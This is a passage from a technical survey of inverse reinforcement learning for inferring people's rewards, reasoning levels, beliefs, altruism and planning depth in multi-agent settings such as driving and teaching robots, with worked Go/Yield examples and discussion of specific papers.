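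They first show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so collecting more data can't change this. An agent that tries to serve such a person also has no safe policy, because for any policy it follows, some reward function makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible case.

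A common response to this kind of result is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue that this makes matters worse. Three absurd explanations are always available:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and takes them.
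- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the opposite of what they want.

A short program can compute a person's behaviour from any explanation of it, and another short program can turn that behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations. So none of these three can be much longer than the simplest explanation of any kind.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to say how each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want would have to include such details. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. The formal part also assumes a reasonable programming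 language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

Every sensible explanation has an opposite of similar length, in which both the reward function and the planner are reversed. In the Go/Yield game, changing the signs of p, c and λ gives a driver who dislikes progress, enjoys collisions and tends to choose the option they like less. Because λp and λc stay the same, this driver behaves exactly like the original in every situation in the table. An observer can rule this driver out only by assuming that λ is positive.

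Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as wanting something and nobody can learn them from behaviour alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards would let an observer infer the rest from data.

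The Go/Yield game supports this hope on a small scale. If the observer assumes that λ is positive and known, that level 0 chooses uniformly, and that the weights stay the same across situations, a few well-chosen situations are enough to find the weights and tell the candidate levels apart. Without these restrictions, varied situations wouldn't be enough, because an arbitrary planner could follow a different rule in each.

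The restrictions are partly testable. With known opponents, for example, the log-odds of going should fall in a straight line as g rises. If observations at three or more values of g don't lie on a line, the model is wrong. But no such test can rule out the driver with reversed signs, because the model always predicts the same behaviour for both drivers.

### When the assumed model is wrong

Restricting the model creates the opposite risk, that the observer identifies a single wrong answer. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this risk for single agents. They imagine an observer with unlimited data who assumes one model of behaviour while the person being watched follows another. They ask whether the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

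The answer depends on the model that the observer assumes:

| Assumed model | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | none | not recoverable even with the correct model |
| Quantal response | any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | only a wrong rationality coefficient |

Quantal response is therefore much safer than assuming perfect choice. But in both columns, the observer must know the discount on future reward and the probabilities of the next state. Skalse and Abate show that almost no natural model of behaviour guarantees even the correct optimal policies if the observer has either one wrong.

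This matters for reasoning levels because a level-k agent treats the other player as part of the environment. An observer who assigns a driver the wrong level is also wrong about what the driver expects to happen next. In Skalse and Abate's terms, this is an error in the transition probabilities, which the standard models are not robust to. From level 2 upwards, the opponent's expected behaviour can also depend on the rewards being inferred, and their theorems don't cover this case.

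An example with the discount shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose we give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The additions cancel out along any path, apart from a term that depends only on where the path starts, so they don't change behaviour, and an observer can't tell whether the true reward includes them. But if the observer assumes a discount of 0.91 when the true one is 0.90, an extra 0.01 · Φ(s′) is left over at every step. If Φ(s′) = 1,000, this is a spurious bonus of 10 for entering s′.

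*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that, for a very wide class of models, arbitrarily small errors in the discount, the transition probabilities or the observed behaviour can be enough to make the inferred reward badly wrong. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had thought that a nearly correct discount would presumably lead to a nearly correct reward.

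These results concern guarantees, so they describe the worst case rather than the typical one. They also allow the reward function to take almost any form. Skalse and Abate note that the problems caused by a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities may disappear if the observer considers only a restricted set of reward functions. A driving model with three weights can represent few spurious bonuses of this kind. But if real drivers care about something the three features leave out, the restriction itself introduces error.

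### Values and beliefs in auctions

Econometricians face a similar problem with auctions. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A bidder may bid high because they value the item highly or because they expect aggressive competition.

Suppose a bidder facing one rival bids 60. If they think the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 200, their best bid is half their value, so they value the item at 120. If they expect higher bids, so that the chance of the rival bidding below b is (b/200)², their best bid is two thirds of their value, so they value the item at 90. Adding a second such rival separates these explanations, because the bidder would raise their bid to 80 in the first case and to only 72 in the second.

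Grundl and Zhu (2015), in *Identification of First-Price Auctions With Biased Beliefs*, show that this kind of variation, here in the number of bidders, makes it possible to identify both the distribution of bidders' values and what bidders believe about that distribution. In an illustrative application, they could not reject the hypothesis that the beliefs were correct.

An (2017), in *Identification of first-price auctions with non-equilibrium beliefs*, studies bidders whose beliefs follow a level-k model. An uses a method from research on measurement error, where statisticians recover a hidden category from imperfect indicators of it, such as several doctors' diagnoses of the same patient. Here the hidden category is the bidder's level. An shows that the model is identifiable and applies it to US Forest Service timber auctions, where the estimates suggest that bidders' beliefs differ.

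The Go/Yield game illustrates how several imperfect indicators can reveal a hidden level. Suppose half of all drivers are level 1 and go 73% of the time, and half are level 2 and go 40% of the time. An observer who sees each driver once learns only that drivers go 57% of the time on average. If the observer sees each driver three times, 23% of drivers go every time, compared with 18% if all drivers had the same probability of going. The frequencies of going in one encounter, in both of two and in all three give three equations, which determine three unknowns, namely the share of drivers in one group and each group's probability of going.

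The observer still doesn't know which group is level 1. Suppose all drivers share the same weights. If the group that goes 73% of the time is level 1 and the other is level 2, then p = 2 and c = 1. If the labels are swapped, p = 3.44 and c = 3.83 fit equally well. In the earlier comparison of the two scores for reward weights, the exact score was highest at the true collision cost, but the observer already knew p. If p were also unknown, the exact score would be equally high at both pairs.

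Repeatedly observing each person therefore shows that people differ, but may not show whether they differ in depth of reasoning. Observing drivers in front of the test car would show this here, because those with p = 2 and c = 1 go 73% of the time and those with p = 3.44 and c = 3.83 go 40% of the time. Knowing how common each level is would also help, unless the two levels are equally common.

### Selfish caution or concern for others

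Drivers may also yield because they care about the other person. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) models each agent as having an intrinsic reward and an altruism level, which is the weight the agent puts on the average intrinsic reward of the others. A level of 0 means the agent is selfish, 1 means it counts others' welfare as much as its own, and a negative level means it wants others to do badly.

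In the Go/Yield game with p = 2 and c = 1, a driver with an altruism level of 0.5 loses 1.5 in a collision and gains 1 by yielding to someone who goes. If the other driver goes with probability g, the advantage of going over yielding is 2 − 4.5g. A selfish driver with a collision cost of 2.5 has the same advantage. These two drivers behave alike for any value of g they expect, so observing them with test cars that have different known probabilities of going can't tell them apart.

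Putting a different person in the other car can separate them. Suppose the other driver is known to have three times as much at stake, both in progress and in a collision, and still goes 40% of the time. The probability of going stays at 60% for the selfish driver but falls from 60% to 12% for the altruistic one.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general result of this kind. An observer who sees each person in two different groups can identify altruism levels exactly and intrinsic rewards up to a constant, provided the groups lead to sufficiently different behaviour. For two-player games, three people who meet in pairs are enough. The proof assumes that everyone follows a quantal response equilibrium with a known rationality coefficient, that people know one another's intrinsic rewards, and that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone.

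In simulated three-player games, their main method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when it used several groups and 0.35 when it used only one, with the same total number of demonstrations. Random guessing has an error of 1. Another of their methods did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), but it was less reliable in four-player games.

They also simulated a kitchen in which slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs, and used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with any chosen level of altruism. With several groups, their method produced partners that became more helpful as the chosen level rose. A competing method used only one group and didn't properly separate altruism from intrinsic reward. Its supposedly altruistic partners didn't help the chef and sometimes did harm.

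## Other hidden variables that look like reasoning depth

A driver who reasons deeply about others can still behave like a shallow reasoner. The driver may misjudge what another driver wants, or may not plan far enough ahead to see the downsides of waiting. Several researchers have built models that infer one of these hidden variables instead of a reasoning level.

### Mistaken beliefs about what others want

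In the Go/Yield game with p = 2, c = 1 and λ = 2, suppose each driver wrongly thinks that the other gains 2 by going first but does not mind a collision. Each works out the quantal response equilibrium of this imagined game, expects the other to go 97% of the time, and so goes only 14% of the time. Because both make the same mistake, both yield in 74% of encounters. If they understood each other and followed the same policy, each would go 60% of the time and both would yield in 16% of encounters.

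This looks very much like shallow reasoning. If level 0 treats the other car as stationary, a level-1 driver who knows the other's rewards goes 13% of the time. It can also look like extreme caution. An observer who knows that p = 2 and λ = 2 and assumes the drivers understand each other would infer a collision cost of about 19 instead of 1.

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil) presents a method for inferring such misunderstandings. In the two-agent case, agent 1 has an objective with parameters θ₁₁ and an estimate, θ₁₂, of agent 2's parameters. It computes a Nash equilibrium of the game with those two objectives and carries out its own part. Agent 2 does the same with its own parameters, θ₂₂, and its estimate of agent 1's, θ₂₁. The recorded behaviour combines agent 1's part of the first equilibrium with agent 2's part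 of the second, so it need not be an equilibrium of the game they are actually playing.

The observer looks for all four sets of parameters together. When the recordings consist of actions with random measurement error, the best estimates minimise

L = ½ Σᵢ Σₜ ‖ uᵢₜ(θᵢᵢ, θᵢⱼ) − yᵢₜ ‖²

where yᵢₜ is agent i's recorded action at time t and uᵢₜ is its action in the equilibrium it imagines.

Here, "level" counts orders of belief rather than steps of reasoning. A "level-1" observer infers what each agent wants, and a "level-2" observer also infers what each agent thinks the others want. Every agent in the model reasons all the way to an equilibrium. Below, "shared-knowledge method" refers to the level-1 method and "mistaken-belief method" refers to the level-2 method.

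The agents' misunderstandings are also limited in kind. Agent 1 may be wrong about agent 2's objective, but it assumes that agent 2 sees the game the same way it does, and never considers that agent 2 may have misjudged agent 1.

### Searching for the beliefs

An equilibrium must satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. Khan and colleagues differentiate these conditions to find how the equilibrium shifts when a parameter changes slightly, then use gradient descent to improve the parameter estimates. Positions and accelerations can take any value, so the method does not need the large grids of states that Tian and colleagues used.

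The search can end at a wrong answer because the loss L is not convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, and the function's value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Khan and colleagues give a counterexample in a linear-quadratic game, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and actions, and the costs are quadratic. Two candidate sets of parameters have losses of 0.061 and 0.603, and the candidate halfway between them has a loss of 0.404, which is above their average of 0.332.

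The two candidates in this example differ only in agent 1's own costs, and all beliefs are set to their true values. The difficulty therefore comes from how equilibrium behaviour depends on costs, and it exists even when the observer doesn't have to search over beliefs.

Khan and colleagues also ask how badly the shared-knowledge method can fit agents who misunderstand each other. In a linear-quadratic game, the equilibrium conditions form a linear system with a matrix M that depends on the objectives. If Mᵢ is the matrix of the game that agent i imagines, M is that of the true game and zᵢ is the solution that agent i computes, the smallest loss of the shared-knowledge method satisfies

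L ≤ ½ Σᵢ [ σ_max(Mᵢ − M) / σ_min(M) · ‖zᵢ‖ ]²

Here σ_max and σ_min are a matrix's largest and smallest singular values, the most and least it can stretch a vector. The bound is zero if everyone understands everyone else, and it grows as the imagined games differ more from the true one.

They also state a lower bound, meant to show that some error must remain. This result is less secure because its proof treats the best fit as if it had to match each agent's whole imagined equilibrium, although the loss counts only each agent's own actions. For example, suppose an agent starts 10 units from its target and makes one move of 6 units towards it. If the agent minimises half the square of its move plus a weight times half the squared remaining distance, a weight of 1.5 explains the move exactly, because 1.5 × 4 = 6. An observer who can set this weight freely for each agent gets a perfect fit,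 whatever the agents believed about each other.

Longer recordings are harder to explain away like this. In simulated games of three time steps, the shared-knowledge method fitted much worse as the games the agents imagined they were playing grew more different, while the mistaken-belief method kept the loss lower. The mistaken-belief method was guaranteed some advantage because it had twelve parameters and the shared-knowledge method had six. Comparing how well the two methods predict new encounters would be a stronger test.

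### A lane change that stalls

Khan and colleagues' driving experiment also uses simulated agents. Two cars travel almost side by side on a two-lane road, and both drivers want to be in the lane that one of them already occupies. The cars start 2.2 metres apart and must stay at least 2 metres apart. In 64 simulations, the researchers varied where each driver thought the other wanted to go.

When both drivers had correct beliefs, the lane change went smoothly. With moderate mistakes, they often still completed it, though some of the manoeuvres were aggressive. Larger mistakes often led to a deadlock. Between those two levels, some pairs got stuck at first and then resolved the deadlock.

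Khan and colleagues applied both inference methods to one encounter that began with a deadlock. For about the first six seconds, both methods wrongly estimated that the drivers were aiming near the centre of the road. The mistaken-belief method also inferred that each driver thought the other was aiming there, which could explain the deadlock but was not its true cause.

Once the second car began to change lanes, the estimate of what its driver believed quickly became correct. The estimate of the first driver's belief moved in the right direction but never reached the true value. After the cars separated, the first driver would have behaved the same way whatever they believed about the second, so further recordings contained no more information about that belief.

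By the end, both methods had found the lane the drivers wanted, so in this encounter modelling mistaken beliefs helped explain the delay more than it improved the final estimate of the objectives.

### Beliefs formed by watching a teammate

People can also correct their beliefs about each other as they interact. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) presents a two-stage method, MIRL-ToM, for cases where people work together without knowing each other's goals.

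The observer first chooses a few reward profiles, each a guess at what a teammate might want. At every step of a recording, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each profile, as with reasoning levels. The observer assumes that the other teammate has watched the same actions and formed the same beliefs.

The observer then solves a separate maximum-entropy IRL problem for each person, simulating the teammate by drawing on the profiles in proportion to their current probabilities. The observer doesn't have to compute an equilibrium and can solve the problems in parallel.

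MIRL-ToM infers people's beliefs from what they have seen, while Khan and colleagues infer them from what people do. If a driver ignores clear evidence and keeps a false belief, MIRL-ToM will still assign that driver the belief a careful Bayesian would hold.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue task with a medic and an explorer. Only the medic can triage victims, call for help or wait, and both must be in the same place and act together to evacuate someone. The recordings were 16 runs of 25 steps each by agents who knew each other's rewards. The table compares some of the true weights with the learned ones.

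| Reward weight | True value | Learned with the teammate's true profile | Learned with beliefs over true, opposite and random profiles | Learned with beliefs over random, task-only and social-only profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuating | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: triage | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: evacuating | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
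| Explorer: searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: answering calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The learned rewards reproduced behaviour much better than you might expect from these weights. With the last set of profiles, the medic's feature totals differed from the recordings by 4.5 out of roughly 34. Running the true rewards again with new random choices gave a difference of 2.4. For the explorer, the difference was 1.3 with the learned rewards and 2.3 with the true rewards.

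Even when the observer knew the teammate's true profile, the medic seemed to value waiting slightly more than evacuating, though the true weight on evacuating was 21 times the weight on waiting. Wrong beliefs cannot explain this error. The medic often has to wait for the explorer before an evacuation, so the two occur together in the recordings, and the method may assign a reward to waiting itself.

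The choice of profiles can also make the method fail. When the observer assumed that each agent always believed its teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the weights never settled. This is probably because evacuation needs both agents. If the simulated teammate never helps, no weight on evacuation can reproduce the recorded evacuations, so the algorithm keeps changing the weights.

Wu and colleagues conclude that including profiles with opposite goals prevents convergence. Their results support the narrower claim that holding to a bad profile regardless of the evidence prevents it. One of the successful tests also included the opposite profile, but Bayesian updates had reduced its probability to almost zero by the end of the runs.

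In the final test, the simulated agents started out unsure of each other's goals and learned about them during the task. Again, the rewards that MIRL-ToM found produced similar behaviour, with a difference of 2.6 for each agent. Wu and colleagues did not test the method on people, who might not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule or consider the same profiles as the observer.

### Planning that stops early

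Planning depth is the number of steps into the future that someone considers. It is different from reasoning level, since even a driver alone on a road, with nobody to reason about, has a planning depth. A person can understand everyone else and still act badly because they stop planning too soon.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats the time a person spends planning as a hidden variable. In its example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange one when the route is easy to find. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is no longer than before but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star.

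Under ordinary quantal response, the agent would choose each action with the same probability in both mazes, because that probability depends only on the action's true value, which doesn't change. A planner that stops early can explain the change in behaviour, since the agent never finds the route to the orange star in the second maze.

In their model, a person or group has a distribution over planning budgets, and the probability of an action is

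P(a | s) = Σ P(b) · π_b(a | s)

where the sum runs over the budgets b, and π_b is the policy of someone who runs a given planning algorithm for b steps. The observer fits the rewards and the distribution of budgets together by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. This resembles the score in Tian and colleagues' room-crossing algorithm, except that each action here can come from a different budget.

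The model suits anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. Running such an algorithm for 20 steps also produces its answers after 1, 2 and 5 steps, so considering all the shorter budgets adds little computation. The level-k recursion has the same advantage.

Jacob and colleagues first tried the model on simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps in a maze with five exits. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly. A model with a temperature in place of a budget found no significant differences between the agents. On new states, the budget model predicted 44% of actions correctly, compared with 20% for the temperature model. Choosing one of the four directions at random would be right 25% of the time, so the temperature model is a weak baseline here.

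Jacob and colleagues attribute the budget model's remaining errors to its reward estimates. Some errors must also come from noise in the agents' choices. If the reward estimates are inaccurate, the test shows that an observer can learn how far someone plans without accurately learning what they want.

### Budgets in language and chess

The language test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener must pick it out. A literal speaker simply describes the colour, while a pragmatic speaker considers how a literal listener would understand each description. For example, a pragmatic speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a better example of purple.

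The budget here is the number of times the speaker and listener reason about each other, so it is a reasoning level, with literal language as level 0. The model inferred that speakers reasoned beyond the literal meaning only in the hardest rounds. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by how often they won, the weakest group appeared entirely literal, and the stronger groups were a mixture.

These differences hardly affected predictions of which colour the speaker meant. The purely literal model was right 83.3% of the time. With players grouped by skill, the budget model was right 84.0% of the time and the temperature model 83.9%. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the figures were 82.7% and 83.5%. The main evidence for the inferred budgets is therefore that they vary sensibly with skill and difficulty.

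In chess, everyone wants to win, so the reward is known. Jacob and colleagues fitted the budget of a tree-search algorithm to games from the website Lichess. The budget model predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 42.1% for a model without search. It also did better than another model that varied how much the search relied on typical human moves, but only by about 50 to 65 moves out of 12,040 when players were grouped by their own rating or by time limit.

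The fitted budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The fitting did not force this pattern, so it is useful evidence that the budgets measure something real. But searching further in chess also means considering more of the opponent's replies, so a larger budget could reflect longer planning, deeper reasoning about the opponent, or both.

Rawat and Rust describe a related model from 2020 in which people's attention is limited. Getting information about their situation takes effort, and the observer infers how much effort together with their rewards. For example, a driver may miss a gap in traffic because they didn't look for one.

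### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

A person may plan further ahead in some situations than in others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let planning depth change with the state. They point out that Tian and colleagues keep the reasoning level constant within a demonstration.

Kim and colleagues' method learns one reward function for each person and several policies that share it. A policy of depth h adds up the rewards over the next h steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Once these policies are trained, another model, called a router, learns how much weight to give each depth in each state.

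They applied this to 52 people crossing simulated roads on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The cars in the crossing task follow fixed rules, so the pedestrians have no other minds to reason about. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes not used for fitting.

| Method | Crossing on foot | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL, with no limit on planning | 0.549 | 0.629 |
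| Depth mixture fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depth varies with the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying actions without learning a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

The second row is the closest equivalent to a constant level per demonstration. Letting the depth vary adds 3.0 percentage points in the crossing task, about a third of the improvement over standard IRL, and 4.3 points in the overtaking task, about half of the improvement. The method that simply copies actions still predicts best, unsurprisingly, since Kim and colleagues trained it directly to predict.

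The assumption about planning affected predictions more than it affected the rewards. The rewards learned with and without limited foresight had a correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. The correlations between two runs of the variable-depth method with different random starts were only slightly higher, at 0.80 and 0.87.

Near cars, the inferred depth fell in the crossing task but rose in the overtaking task. This could mean that people adapt their planning to the situation, but Kim and colleagues give several reasons for caution. On the highway, each person's shift in depth reproduced poorly between training runs, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.28. The method also found shifts in simulated people whose depth did not depend on the state, typically 0.18 steps in the crossing task and 0.43 in the overtaking task. For simulated people whose depth did vary with the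 state, the typical shifts were 0.73 and 0.97.

They also warn that if people choose more noisily near a car, their depth could appear to change even though they plan equally far ahead throughout. The differences between policies of different depths in their model also depend partly on errors in the learned estimates of later rewards, so depth is not simply how far a person looks ahead. They show that if those estimates were perfect, policies of every depth would on average receive the same training signal.

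### One hesitation with four explanations

Suppose a driver reaches a gap and waits, although going would have been better. Four simple models of this driver show how further observations could explain the wait. All four use p = 2 and c = 1, with λ = 2 unless stated otherwise.

- **Shallow reasoning.** The driver is level 1 and expects the other car to drive on as if the road were empty.
- **Wrong belief.** The driver reasons to equilibrium but thinks that the other driver does not mind a collision.
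- **Short planning.** The driver expects to be let in. Merging costs 0.9 in discomfort now and gains 2.9 when the lane ends four seconds later, for a total of 2. The driver looks only two seconds ahead and sees just the discomfort.
- **Noise.** The driver understands the situation and plans far enough ahead but chooses carelessly, with λ = 0.2.

The table gives each driver's probability of going in ordinary encounters and after three changes to the situation.

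| Explanation | Ordinary encounter | Other car is known to stop | Driver learns that the other also has c = 1 | Lane ends within two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow reasoning | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Wrong belief | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Short planning | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Noise | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Repeating the ordinary encounter separates noise from each of the other three explanations, because a careless driver goes about half the time, while the other drivers nearly always wait. By the earlier calculation, about nine independent encounters would usually be enough for 95% confidence.

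The observer can tell short planning from shallow reasoning or a wrong belief by watching what the driver does when the driver knows the other car will stop. A driver who was worried about the other car now goes, but a driver who sees only the immediate discomfort still waits. If the encounter is instead moved closer to the end of the lane, the driver who plans only a short way ahead goes and the worried driver still waits.

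Shallow reasoning and a wrong belief give the same result in both of these tests. The observer can separate them by correcting the belief about the other driver's rewards. A level-1 driver ignores the correction because they expect the other car to drive on regardless. A driver who held the wrong belief goes 60% of the time once both drivers understand each other and follow the same policy.

If carelessness varies between situations, repetition may not be enough, and the observer should also change the stakes. With a car known to stop, multiplying every reward by ten raises the careless driver's probability of going, from 0.60 to 0.98. The short-sighted driver becomes even less likely to go, because the discomfort is the only part of the reward they see.

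Kim and colleagues suggest using time pressure to test foresight. This could help distinguish short planning from a fixed false belief, but it is less useful for distinguishing short planning from shallow reasoning about others, because a hurried driver may both plan less far ahead and reason less deeply.

Several of these explanations can also be true at once. A driver may reason only one step, misjudge the other driver and plan only two seconds ahead. An observer who models only one of these hidden variables will tend to attribute the effects of all three to that variable or to the reward weights.

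Ordinary traffic provides some of these comparisons. Drivers reach gaps at different distances from the end of a lane, and sometimes the car beside them has clearly stopped. An indicator light can correct a false belief about which lane another driver wants, so if a hesitant driver moves as soon as the other car signals, the hesitant driver had probably misjudged where that car was going.

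## When the learner is one of the players

So far the observer has only watched people interact, like a camera above a road. A household robot or an automated car also takes part in the interactions it observes. People may act differently because they know it is learning from them, and its actions affect what they do next.

### People who teach

Suppose a person shows a robot the way across a garden. The robot knows it may use the pavement, but not whether it may walk on the grass. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use this example to distinguish two kinds of demonstrator.

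A literal human simply pursues the reward. If the robot may walk on the grass, she is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, because both routes are equally good. A pedagogic human chooses actions that help the robot infer the reward, so she always walks on the grass when it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both humans keep to the pavement.

A literal learner assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes she is pedagogic. Suppose each starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees her on the pavement. The literal learner raises the probability to two thirds, because a literal human would take the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed. The pedagogic learner becomes certain that the grass is off limits, because a pedagogic human would never take the pavement if the grass were allowed.

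These definitions form a hierarchy much like the level-k model. The literal learner responds to the literal human, the pedagogic human to the literal learner, and the pedagogic learner to the pedagogic human, and the hierarchy could continue. The literal human pursues the reward, unlike a level-0 player who acts at random, so even behaviour at the bottom of the hierarchy carries information about the reward.

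### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this situation as a Markov game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Because the reward is shared, the robot has a reason to learn the function, and the human has a reason to teach it so that the robot's later actions earn more reward for both.

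*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, summarises two of their results. First, it is not optimal in this game for the human to act as well as she can on her own, which is the behaviour ordinary IRL assumes. Second, finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single-agent problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent cannot see the whole state, so it plans using probabilities for the hidden part, which here is the reward function.

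The reduced problem can be enormous because each of its actions has to specify what the human would do under every possible reward function. With five human actions and eight reward functions, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the human knows the reward and everything the robot knows. Their method also allows for humans who don't choose perfectly. It let them solve larger games, in which the human taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she earned more reward as a result.

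Fisac and colleagues pursue the same idea in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), where they use "pragmatic" for a learner that expects the human to teach. The benefit depends on whether the human is actually teaching, which a robot may not know.

### When the learner assumes the wrong kind of human

In the garden example, suppose the robot gains 3 by crossing the grass when that is allowed, loses 1 by crossing when it is not, and gets 0 for staying on the pavement. After seeing the human on the pavement, the literal learner still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that crossing is allowed. Its expected reward for crossing is 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3, or about 0.33, so it crosses. The pedagogic learner stays on the pavement. If the grass is off limits half the time, the average rewards are as follows.

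| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Milli and Dragan prove a ranking of the four pairs that holds, with ties possible, in any game where both players have the same payoff. Two pedagogic players do best, followed by a pedagogic human with a literal learner, two literal players, and then a literal human with a pedagogic learner.

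The proof takes three steps. First, the pedagogic learner makes a best response to the pedagogic human, so no other learner does better with her. Second, the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal learner as the literal human does, because her teaching is designed for that learner. Third, the literal learner makes a best response to the literal human, so the pedagogic learner can't do better with her. The proof still holds if people teach imperfectly, as long as their attempts to teach don't make the results with a literal learner worse.

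Milli and Dragan conclude that it is safer to assume a literal human. This is right about the worst case, since a literal learner's lowest payoff is never below a pedagogic learner's. But a designer chooses the learner and not the human, and comparing worst cases doesn't determine which learner has the higher average payoff. In the garden example, the pedagogic learner's average is higher if more than a third of people teach.

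### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Each person moved through a small grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. The learner had to work out the right one from the person's path.

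One group earned money only for their own points. The other group heard that another person would watch their demonstration and then move through a different grid, and that they would also earn money for that person's points. This group more often visited several safe colours, and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles to show that the tiles were safe.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were not trying to teach than the literal learner did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic learner had done better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

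So real teachers must differ from the model. Milli and Dragan found that the pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of people in the teaching group. When they simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner was still more accurate than the literal one, so the mixture explains only part of the result. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

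Giving the pedagogic learner a better model of people did not make its reward inferences more accurate either. The model mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour, and it predicted the teachers' actions much better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model.

Milli and Dragan show with a small example how better prediction can even lead to worse inference. People want either A or B, and the learner considers both equally likely. In nine observations, those who want A take action 1 twice and action 2 once, and those who want B take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. An accurate model with exactly these frequencies makes the actions four times as probable as a model that swaps the two frequencies for B. Yet the accurate model gives the nine correct answers a joint probability of 0.125, and the inaccurate one gives them 0.148. (The paper prints a wrong exponent for the second figure, which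 would reverse the result.)

The inaccurate model does better because two of its errors cancel out. It assumes even odds, although twice as many observations come from people who want B, and its swapped frequencies happen to compensate. With the right odds, the accurate model gives the correct answers a probability of 0.148 and the inaccurate one 0.128. Improving one part of a model while another part stays wrong can therefore make its results worse. This can easily happen when a learner has to model rewards, levels and noise together.

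The experiment is limited as evidence about robots because the participants thought they were teaching another person, and people may teach a machine differently. But it does show that a learner can become less accurate by assuming people take one more step of reasoning, even when those people were asked to take it.

Even when agents share a goal, they still need to know how their partners think. Jin, Hong and Rinard (2022) study pairs of agents that want the same thing and have full information but search different numbers of moves ahead. They give examples in which this difference alone makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. They propose that an agent keep a probability distribution over its partner's capacity and use it to plan.

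### Planning against a posterior over levels

An automated car can do the same with a driver's reasoning level. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, the car starts with a 50% probability that the other driver is level 1 and 50% that they are level 2. It treats the level as a hidden part of the state, updates its posterior after each move, and predicts the other driver by averaging over both levels.

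The car then looks for the actions with the highest expected reward over the next three seconds, among those that give at least a 99% probability of keeping a safe distance throughout. At a crossroads, a safe distance is at least 1.2 car lengths, or 6 metres.

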